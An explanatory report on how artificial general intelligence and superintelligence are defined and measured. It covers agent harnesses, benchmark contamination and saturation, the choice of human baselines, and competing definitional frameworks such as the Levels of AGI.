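# Defining superintelligence and comparing artificial and human general capability

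## What is being compared: how well machines perform and how widely

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across most kinds of cognitive task. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is an AI system that far exceeds humans across virtually all of them. Researchers, companies and critics disagree about whether AGI already exists and how near superintelligence is. They interpret the evidence differently, and they also use the terms differently, because these rough definitions leave open which humans and tasks count and how large the margin has to be. Almost all the systems in dispute today are built around a large language model.

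### Models, agents and harnesses

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. In training, the program repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous quantity of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the right word a little more likely next time. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and to work through problems in steps. Predicting words well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, as Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026).

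On its own, a model turns an input into an output and stops. An agent is a model running in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and a description of the situation, and the model outputs an action, such as running a program or clicking a button. The software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next action. This repeats until the agent finishes the job or reaches a set limit.

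The harness is the software around the model. It determines which tools the model can use, what carries over from one request to the next, and how the system handles a history too long to keep in full, as the technology site TNW explained in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026). The choice of harness can greatly change a model's score. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test for AI published by the foundation ARC Prize, consists of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), ARC Prize reported that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve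 the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. With the OpenAI-specific harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with the reasoning setting at "none".

Comparing scores from different harnesses is meaningless. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8% came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large jump.

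Which score to use depends on what one wants to know. OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this in August 2026. According to The Decoder, OpenAI held that a benchmark always measures the setup along with the model, while ARC Prize defended a single standard setup as the fair way to compare companies. ARC Prize has the better case for ranking models, but it is less clear who is right about comparing a machine with a person, since a person playing the same games remembers what they were thinking one move ago.

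In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favor testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They point out that companies often do not disclose how their systems work internally, and that the parts may not be separable anyway. They concede that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

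### Benchmarks, contamination and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, has 500 tasks, each based on a real problem report from an open-source software project. The model receives the report and the code from before the problem was fixed, and has to write a fix. A task counts as solved only if the resulting code passes every one of a set of automatic tests that the model does not see. The score is the percentage of tasks solved.

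A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or answers appear in the model's training text. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents contamination in models from three companies. OpenAI tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for certain tasks all three could reproduce the original human fix or word-for-word details of the problem. OpenAI compared this to giving students the exam questions and answers in advance, which means they will do better than students who never saw them, even if they don't memorise them.

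The same audit also found faulty tests that lowered scores. OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair could fail. Because contamination also raised scores, the best models' results at the time, around 80%, were not a reliable measure of their ability, and OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark.

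The usual protection against contamination is a held-out test, whose items stay private so that no system can have trained on them. Burnell and colleagues recommend such tests for measuring progress towards AGI.

A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close together, and so near the maximum, that it no longer separates the best systems. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the size of difference that chance alone would produce. The index is close to 1 when the top systems are indistinguishable and close to 0 when their scores are well apart. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined, 29 scored 0.7 or above, which they count as high saturation.

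The count of saturated benchmarks depends on how chance variation is estimated. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n items as if it had only √n, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. Take a 500-item test on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%. Their method gives a standard error of about 7.4 percentage points and an index of about 0.85, which is high saturation. Counting all 500 items reduces the standard error to about 1.6 points and the index to about 0.02, which is low saturation. When the researchers tried this change, the ranking of benchmarks hardly moved (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is therefore less certain than the finding that some are much more saturated than others.

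Saturation is different from reaching human level. Models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another. Their scores can also cluster far below the human score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Saturation isn't always a fault, since on a sound test it may simply mean that machines have mastered the task. Keeping a benchmark private may not prevent saturation. The private benchmarks in the sample were about as saturated as the public ones, but there were only four of them, so this is weak evidence.

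Companies use the word "saturate" more loosely. On its launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI wrote that the model "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4, a hard mathematics benchmark, with a score of 98%. One model's score near the maximum shows that the test has little room left to measure that model's improvement, but not that the test no longer distinguishes it from its rivals.

### Level and generality

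Level is how well a system does a task, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do at all. People often confuse the two, which causes much of the disagreement over AGI.

A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any human, but it does nothing outside arithmetic. Its performance is superhuman and its generality is close to nil. The first large language models were much more general. They would attempt translations, summaries, rhymes and questions about history, but often did them badly. Musser describes them as general "though barely articulate".

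A chess engine, like a calculator, is superhuman only at a narrow task. It cannot explain its move or play a different game from a written description of the rules. This narrowness is easier to miss in chess because the game was long a showpiece of human intellect, so a program that beats every living player looks like a step towards a general mind. More recent examples are AlphaGo, which surpassed the best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) rules out both as superintelligence because each is superhuman in a single domain.

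Whether someone thinks AGI has arrived can depend entirely on whether they have generality or level of performance in mind. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued from generality that it had arrived, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. The same models would have failed a test of level that required them to work as well as a competent professional.

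Performance and generality are both matters of degree. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term AGI, conceded that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, since every system handles some kinds of problem better than others (Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011)). A general system also has a separate level of performance for each task. Current models are strong in some abilities and weak in others, an uneven profile that the literature often calls "jagged" and that a single average score hides.

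### Four blanks in "better than humans"

The claim that a machine is better than humans can be checked only if it specifies the tasks, the humans used for comparison, the tools and time allowed, and how much better the machine is.

ARC Prize filled them in unusually fully when it reported that Astra had surpassed its human baseline.

| Blank | What ARC Prize compared |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions |
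| Humans | About 500 members of the public, with no selection for puzzle skill; on each level, the median of those who completed it |
| Tools and time | Astra in the OpenAI-specific harness; people in 90-minute sessions, without a code interpreter or scratch pad |
| Margin | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average |

Changing any one entry changes the claim. The best players in the sample would have been harder to beat than the median player. The baseline also leaves out people who never completed a level, which makes it somewhat more demanding than "the average person". The margin is measured in actions, and the comparison looks quite different in money. The Astra run cost $17,332, while ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same sum would have bought more than 1,300 human attempts. ARC Prize did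 not claim that the result amounted to AGI, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

When people describe a comparison, they most often leave out which tools were allowed. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of memory for historical events. If the machine can search the internet, the test measures its ability to search instead of its memory. Burnell and colleagues therefore want human participants to have the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system. This makes the comparison fair, but a threshold set by human performance keeps changing because, as Genewein and colleagues observe, people with better technology and education can do more.

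### Where the term AGI came from

The first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Mark Gubrud (1997) worried that new technologies, including artificial general intelligence, would set off an arms race. He meant machines that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can gather general knowledge, reason with it and take over wherever industrial or military operations would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people.

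Few AI researchers noticed. Some years later, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date his suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so". Goertzel avoided the rival term "strong AI" because it implied that everyone else's work was weak, and because philosophers already used it for John Searle's question of whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

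In *Artificial general intelligence* (2007), Goertzel and Pennachin gave that name to a line of research aimed explicitly at engineering general intelligence in the short term. They said such a system should have some self-understanding and self-control, and be able to solve varied problems, including kinds unknown when its makers built it. They used "general" to mean breadth and the capacity to learn, and did not require human-level performance.

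The meaning of AGI has since shifted towards superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who now use the term mean what he would call ASI. Carelessness is not the only reason. Gubrud had already argued that "merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability", because a machine does not tire and its owners can copy it without twenty years of schooling. The early AGI researchers also expected their machines to go beyond the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point". The idea of superintelligence goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought it to a wide public in 2014. OpenAI's charter then defined AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a higher standard than matching them.

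Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call the term AGI "a vague signifier" and argue that its definitions mainly suit the economic interests of whoever offers them. One can agree that the term is vague without accepting their claim about motive. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

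Four questions follow. How should AGI and superintelligence be defined so that the terms refer to something definite? How do machines compare with people on measures of knowledge, reasoning and whole jobs? What judgement and control does that leave to humans? What evidence would settle the comparison for someone who doubts the answer?

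## Which humans set the standard

"Human-level" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which humans. Researchers use at least eight standards, from a person with no training to an organisation the size of a research field. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) concludes that human-level intelligence is "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold".

### Eight comparators, from lowest to highest

The lowest standard is an unskilled person. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classes a system as "emerging" AGI if it equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled human, in the wording of a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. This standard is very low for anything people have to learn. Someone who has never studied Japanese cannot translate it at all, so a system that translates a few sentences correctly already meets it.

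Another possible standard is the median adult. Genewein and colleagues use AGI to mean roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the "competent" level of Morris and colleagues, but that level refers to the median of *skilled* adults, which can be far higher. For example, the median radiologist can read a chest X-ray, which the median adult cannot do. One argument for a low bar is that ordinary people are generally intelligent, so a definition that most of them would fail must be wrong. *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument. A commenter there proposed using the median human who has received appropriate training, a standard that would cover reading X-rays.

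Burnell and colleagues recommend a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. They want the sample to cover the range of human ability, but they also want to test knowledge and skills that people usually develop through schooling.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. It explicitly rules out a "superhuman aggregate" of everything that all well-educated people know. But its sample questions include the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Few individuals could answer all three, so a full score seems to require more than the definition does.

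Professionals set a higher standard. Morris and colleagues place their "expert" level at the 90th percentile of skilled adults. The best expert is a higher standard still, and IBM used it when it matched its chess computer Deep Blue against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Benchmark developers can rarely recruit the best person alive. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as its expert baseline. If exactly two people attempt a task, the better of them is on average at the 67th percentile of the group they come from, so the baseline can be well below the best expert.

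A pool of experts is a much harder standard to meet because it succeeds whenever any member does. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle test from ARC Prize. Of 13,405 human attempts, 62% succeeded, yet essentially every task was solved by at least one person. A system that scored 80% would therefore do better than the average attempt but worse than the pool.

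The highest standard is a large organised group of people, which Genewein and colleagues use for superintelligence. Its members can divide the work, check one another's work and build on earlier results for years, so the group can do things no member could do alone.

### One system against all eight

This example scores an invented system on five tasks: a general-knowledge quiz, translating a contract, drafting a report, diagnosing a patient from written notes, and learning a new board game. The numbers below are its percentiles within each comparison population, where 100 means it beats everyone. It needs 50 to match a median person and 90 to match a 90th-percentile professional. For the quiz and the game, the "professionals" are competitive players.

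| Comparator | Quiz | Contract | Report | Diagnosis | New game | Tasks matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled person | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| Median adult | 100 | 99 | 95 | 99 | 60 | 5 |
| Median adult with upper secondary education | 100 | 99 | 94 | 99 | 53 | 5 |
| Median university graduate | 100 | 99 | 89 | 98 | 45 | 4 |
| 90th-percentile professional | 100 | 92 | 70 | 60 | 20 | 2 |
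| Best expert | yes | no | no | no | no | 1 |
| All experts pooled | no | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| Large organised group | no | no | no | no | no | 0 |

The system is the same in every row. It beats every individual at the quiz but loses to the pool, because the pool knows whatever any of its members knows.

The verdict also depends on how many tasks the system has to match. If it has to match all five, it no longer counts as human-level when compared with a university graduate. If it only has to match most of them, it counts as human-level until it is compared with a 90th-percentile professional. The research group AI Impacts sums up the effect of requiring all of them as "'Human-level' is superhuman", because by the time a system's weakest ability reaches the human standard, most of its other abilities are far above it.

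### Whether "human-level" is undefined

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human-level" does not name a definite property. People differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way to combine scores and no fixed allowance of resources. Even a representative human would not be general, he adds, because humans are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine. He concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a definition.

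He proposes that any claim of AGI should have the form AGI(A | 𝒯, μ, Π, B). Here A is the system, 𝒯 is the family of tasks, μ is how often each task comes up, Π is the scoring rule and B is the budget of computation, memory, practice, time and tool use. The system's average performance is then

G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with each task τ drawn from 𝒯 according to μ.

Majumdar proves that the same system can qualify under one μ and fail under another. The proof puts all the weight first on a task the system does well, then on one it does badly. In the example above, the system would score above every individual on a test of only quizzes, and below the median graduate on a test of only new games. This shows that the mix of tasks matters, but it relies on mixes that nobody would propose.

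He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can overturn the verdict, but his theorem requires a change larger than the failure rate the standard permits. Suppose a standard allows a system to fail 10% of tasks, and the system fails 3%. The tasks it fails would have to gain more than seven percentage points of the mix before the system lost the label.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), gives a fuller defence of the claim that humans are not general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, yet ordinary software beats him easily, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory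 and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have finite time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is probably true, and it is a reason not to call humans "general", but they can still serve as a standard because a comparator does not have to be good at everything.

Variation between people doesn't prevent a comparison either, if someone stipulates a standard. Healthy people differ in the amount of haemoglobin in their blood, so laboratories set a reference range, typically the middle 95% of results from a specified group of healthy people, with separate ranges for men and women. Although the limits are conventions, whether a patient's result falls within them is a matter of fact. Majumdar could accept this, because he holds that claims of AGI are undefined only while the tasks, scoring and resources are unstated. His argument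 works against the unqualified term "human-level" but not against a fully specified comparison.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the conditions under which people are tested affect the standard they set for AI. Participants answered 960 questions about pictures. They saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and saw the question either before the picture or only afterwards. Their accuracy ranged from 66.9% with the brief view and the question afterwards to 81.0% with unlimited viewing and the question first. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people in the hardest condition and only 6 beat them in the easiest. Kang and colleagues recommend the easiest condition as the standard, because it most resembles how models are tested and because participants agreed with one another most in it. They warn that it is not a ceiling on human ability, since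 people could not zoom in and may have been unable to see some small details.

A human comparator has to suit the purpose of the comparison, so the choice can't be settled by stipulation. Medical reference ranges, similarly, are useful because results outside them often go with illness. Someone who wants to know whether a machine could do a radiologist's work needs to compare it with the median radiologist, while someone worried that a machine could outwit a national security agency needs to compare it with an organised group.

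### A standard that moves with the tools

Margondai and colleagues describe AI as improving against a human baseline "that does not improve at all". That is roughly true of unaided people, but better tools keep making people more capable.

If the humans in the comparison may use any tool, superintelligence is impossible by definition. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. They therefore limit the group of humans in their superintelligence standard to the technology of 2010. Their AGI standard, by contrast, is the median of today's humans, many of whom use AI.

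Recent benchmarks differ in whether they let human participants use AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, let its participants use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model used by the agent they were compared with. The stronger of the two human attempts beat the agent on most tasks, but this compares a person directing Opus 4.8 with software directing it. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology skills relevant to biosecurity, told its experts not to use AI. Its developers enforced the rule by collecting screenshots and comparing the experts' answers with AI-written ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants in the "human baseline" could use AI as long as they did not rely on it exclusively, so that baseline includes an unknown amount of AI work.

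*TasteVal* has the most careful rule for its human experts. They had the same AI coder, computing budget and time as the AI being tested, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, because that was the skill under test.

### Fair tools and fair time

Whether a person with a calculator is a fair match for a model with tools depends on what the comparison is for. Margondai and colleagues discuss a test on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An AI system diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of them correctly, while 21 generalist physicians averaged 20%. The researchers had barred the physicians from using search engines or consulting colleagues. The result shows that the system was far better than unaided generalists at unusually hard cases, but it is weak evidence of how the system compares with a hospital, where doctors look things up and send puzzling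 patients to specialists.

A model given the same search engine as a person still has an advantage, because it can read several books in seconds. Time limits matter as much. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks published in 2024, the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. *K-Bench* (2026) reports that the experts were ahead at eight hours because they gained more from the extra time. At 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents, according to Margondai and colleagues. Newer models have presumably changed the point at which experts overtake agents, but a test with a single time limit would still not show it.

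The fairest way to decide whether a human or an AI should do a job is to compare them using their normal working tools and report results at several time limits, along with the cost. It makes more sense to test both without tools when studying a particular mental ability, such as memory.

### How good the existing baselines are

Many published human baselines are too poor, or described in too little detail, for a reader to judge any of this. The "human performance" figure for ImageNet, an influential image-recognition test, came from a single graduate student, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).

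SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which machines overtook people around the start of the 2020s, had more participants but serious faults. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found that on almost every task people answered only a sample of the questions, while machines answered all of them. The human score was an average of individual scores for one task and a majority vote, which pools people's answers, for most of the others. People working on one task were paid an average of $3.60 an hour, which may have reduced their effort.

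The small samples alone could explain some of the "superhuman" results. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, people scored 89.0% on 100 questions, about 3% of the test. The best of the leading systems scored 92.4% on the whole test. With 100 questions, the standard error of the human score is about 3.1 points, so a lead of 3.4 points could easily be due to chance.

Most language-model benchmarks are published without a human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of them from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 32.4% compared their results with a human baseline. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports on benchmarks that pair pictures with questions. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit. Kang and colleagues note that these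 are gaps in documentation, and that the original studies may have been careful. But the gaps leave large discrepancies unexplained. On the benchmark V\*, the published human score is 98.95%, while participants in *HumanVQA* never averaged above 60.6%, although they saw a sample of the questions in a simpler format.

Reporting standards for human baselines now exist. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) includes a stated human performance level among its 46 criteria for a good benchmark. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist for chemical and biological evaluations, covers the number of human participants, their qualifications, how developers recruited them and what resources they had. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why. *K-Bench*, which tests agents on real scientists' requests, has no human baseline, and its developers acknowledge that they do not know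 how far the agents are from human performance.

These comparisons often specify the AI as poorly as the humans. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) analysed papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. The median paper used a model that scored 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time on Epoch AI's capability index, which is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Many of the test dates are estimates, however, and the median gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave a date. Among the full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. A claim that doctors outperform AI may therefore be based on a comparison between unspecified doctors and an outdated model with unknown settings.

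## How artificial general intelligence is defined

A definition of AGI has to specify what a machine must do, as well as which humans to compare it with. Definitions fall into four main families, based on the tasks a machine can do, its mental abilities, the paid work it can do, or its capacity to learn and act independently. The differences mattered little when no machine was close to meeting any of these definitions, but today's systems have uneven abilities and can meet one definition while falling well short of another.

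### Four families of definition

The most common definitions of AGI are based on the tasks a system can do. Google DeepMind's definition, one of several collected in Helen Toner's *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026), is AI "that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The word "cognitive" excludes physical work, so the system does not need a body. Anyone can judge a system this way from its results, without a theory of how minds work. But whoever applies the definition must choose which tasks to test and what counts as "most". The AI critic Gary Marcus tried to settle the choice by naming five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning proofs in ordinary language into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues reply that failing some of these may show that a system is not AGI,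 but passing all five might not be enough to show that it is.

Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which they measure by scoring ten mental abilities. They take the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of data on which test results tend to rise and fall together across people. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each counts for 10% of the score, and a system must score 100% to count as AGI (GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025). Testing the abilities separately makes it harder for a strength in one to hide a gap in another. However, the equal weighting is a choice, and it gives a system with no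 lasting memory the same score as one that is only slow at everything.

OpenAI's Charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition ties the term to something with obvious consequences, but Morris and colleagues point out that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. The set of valuable work also changes. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan observe in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025) that when machines take over a task, its value falls and people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do. Machines could therefore keep taking over work without ever meeting the definition, unless it refers to the jobs of a particular year.

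The last family of definitions concerns learning and autonomy. Murray Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity* (2015) describes AGI as AI that is not specialised and "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". The AI researcher François Chollet's definition is similar and rests on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Goertzel and Pennachin added autonomy, describing an AGI that "controls itself autonomously, with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions". Learning and autonomy do not have to go together, since a system could learn whatever people asked it to learn without ever setting itself a goal. The Charter's phrase "highly autonomous" could mean either choosing goals or only working unsupervised.

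### The Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a grid. The rows are levels of performance, and the two columns are narrow and general systems. Narrow systems do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The grid's examples date from 2023, so the general column does not describe current models.

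| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None |
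| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish | None (this would be ASI) |

The design follows six principles. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, and should cover both generality and performance. It should leave out physical tasks but include metacognitive ones. Demonstrating an ability should be enough without deployment, which law or custom may delay. The test tasks should be ones that people value in real life. The scale should mark stages on the way to artificial general intelligence.

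Morris and colleagues place older definitions of AGI at widely different levels on their grid. Level 1 includes Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived, level 2 includes Shanahan's definition, and level 4 includes the definition in OpenAI's Charter. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, from "no AI" to "AI as an agent", because people can choose to give a capable system little independence.

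The grid requires a general system to reach a given level on "most" tasks. Morris and colleagues decline to specify what share that is, though they expect it to be very high but probably below 100%. A system that reaches the 99th percentile on 80 out of 100 tasks and cannot do the other 20 at all would be a Virtuoso AGI if the required share were 75%, but would not qualify even as an Emerging AGI if it were 90%.

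The two columns also make generality look like a yes-or-no property. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that it comes in degrees and propose six grades: no ability in any domain (G.0), a single task (G.1), a family of related tasks (G.2), several different domains (G.3), most human cognitive domains (G.4) and all of them (G.5). They give AlphaGo G.1 and a Waymo driverless car G.2, because driving combines many tasks. The grid would class both as narrow.

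This criticism applies more to the columns than to the underlying idea of generality, which Morris and colleagues define as the range of tasks on which a system reaches the required performance. That definition already allows for degrees. The new scale also cannot replace the rows, because it does not measure how well a system performs. For example, it puts GPT-3.5 and the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same grade.

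### Scoring the definitions

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) asks how well each kind of definition would let independent judges decide whether a system is AGI. The five criteria are whether competent people could turn the definition into a test and agree on the result, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it is explicit about autonomy, whether it specifies the standard of comparison, and whether results stay comparable over time.

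| Definition scored | Testable | Broad | Explicit on autonomy | Clear standard | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance (composite wording) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic value (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Cognitive make-up (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
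| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Task performance scores badly because the person making the claim can choose the tasks and the humans used for comparison, even after seeing the results. The Charter uses human workers as the standard but doesn't specify the occupations, quality, cost or supervision. The Levels do well on autonomy because they state exactly what part it plays, but they lose marks because nobody has built the benchmark they require. The definitions by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Chollet include specific tests, but neither states whether a system that only responds to prompts can qualify. The people who run the tests can also change them in ways that make old and new scores hard to compare.

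Each definition in use is also audited, without a score, for who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies the verdict, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the definition. Under the Charter's definition, OpenAI could gain from either verdict, because announcing AGI could help it raise money and denying AGI could help it avoid regulation.

The task-performance definition scores low partly because of the method. Aguilera Briones wrote its wording as a composite of common formulations, while the other definitions scored are published texts. The Levels also define general intelligence by task performance, but in more detail, and they score much higher. The low scores are therefore evidence against vague definitions more than against definitions based on tasks. All the scores are also one person's judgements, and nobody has yet checked whether other assessors would agree.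 A high score for testability does not mean that the test is valid. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that a memory test designed for people may measure something different in a machine.

The paper then applies the framework to the familiar argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. This argument mixes two standards, a flaw that better systems would not fix. It is based on the number of tasks, but the comparison with a well-educated adult comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who require a system to match that adult in all ten abilities. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a task-performance definition could support the conclusion that current systems are AGI. Some of that evidence is now out of date. The assessment under Chollet's definition relied on the best 2025 competition entry, which solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles,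 but Astra has since beaten the human baseline on the successor test.

### Three hard cases

The definitions differ most on systems with unfamiliar combinations of abilities. Three imaginary examples follow, with the most natural classification of each under each definition.

| Definition | Does most paid desk work but learns nothing lasting | Learns like a child but knows little | Passes every test, but only with a purpose-built harness |
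|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Yes | No | Yes, if the harness is part of the system |
| Levels of AGI | No, if learning is compulsory | Emerging at most | No, if new tasks defeat it |
| Cognitive make-up | No, 90% at most | No | Doubtful, if the harness hides a missing ability |
| Economic value | Yes, if manual work does not count | No | Yes, if it works without constant help |
| Learning and autonomy | No | Yes for learning, unclear for autonomy | No, if people do the adapting |

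Kapoor and Narayanan imagined a system close to the desk worker: a much more competent version of OpenAI's o3 model that could find any web page and run any program, but could not gain skills from experience without further training. They thought it would arguably be AGI but would still fail badly at many real tasks. Whether it meets the Charter's definition depends on whether "work" includes manual work. Morris and colleagues suspect that the term does not, since OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. It is less clear whether the system qualifies under their own framework, which makes the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality but leaves open whether a system must pass any particular task. Someone studying office employment could reasonably call this system AGI, but the label would mislead an employer who expected it to learn a new role.

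The childlike learner fails every definition except the one based on learning, which seems odd, because children are generally intelligent. The learner might also matter more than the desk worker in the long run, since its developers could teach it once and copy the result. But a definition that counts the potential to learn needs a limit on time and teaching. A child takes about two decades to become a well-educated adult, and without a limit no system could be shown to fail.

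The third system is hard to classify because none of the definitions specifies where the system ends and the harness begins. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, considers the argument that today's models already have the raw intelligence and only need the right software around them. He replies that some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill, and that if nobody has built the software yet, AGI does not yet exist. By the same reasoning, a single harness that worked for every task would count as part of the system. If engineers had to build a new harness for each test, however, the generality would come from them. Morris and colleagues guard against this by letting testers keep adding new tasks. A model that downloads a chess engine when asked to play chess is a different case, because the model itself finds the tool.

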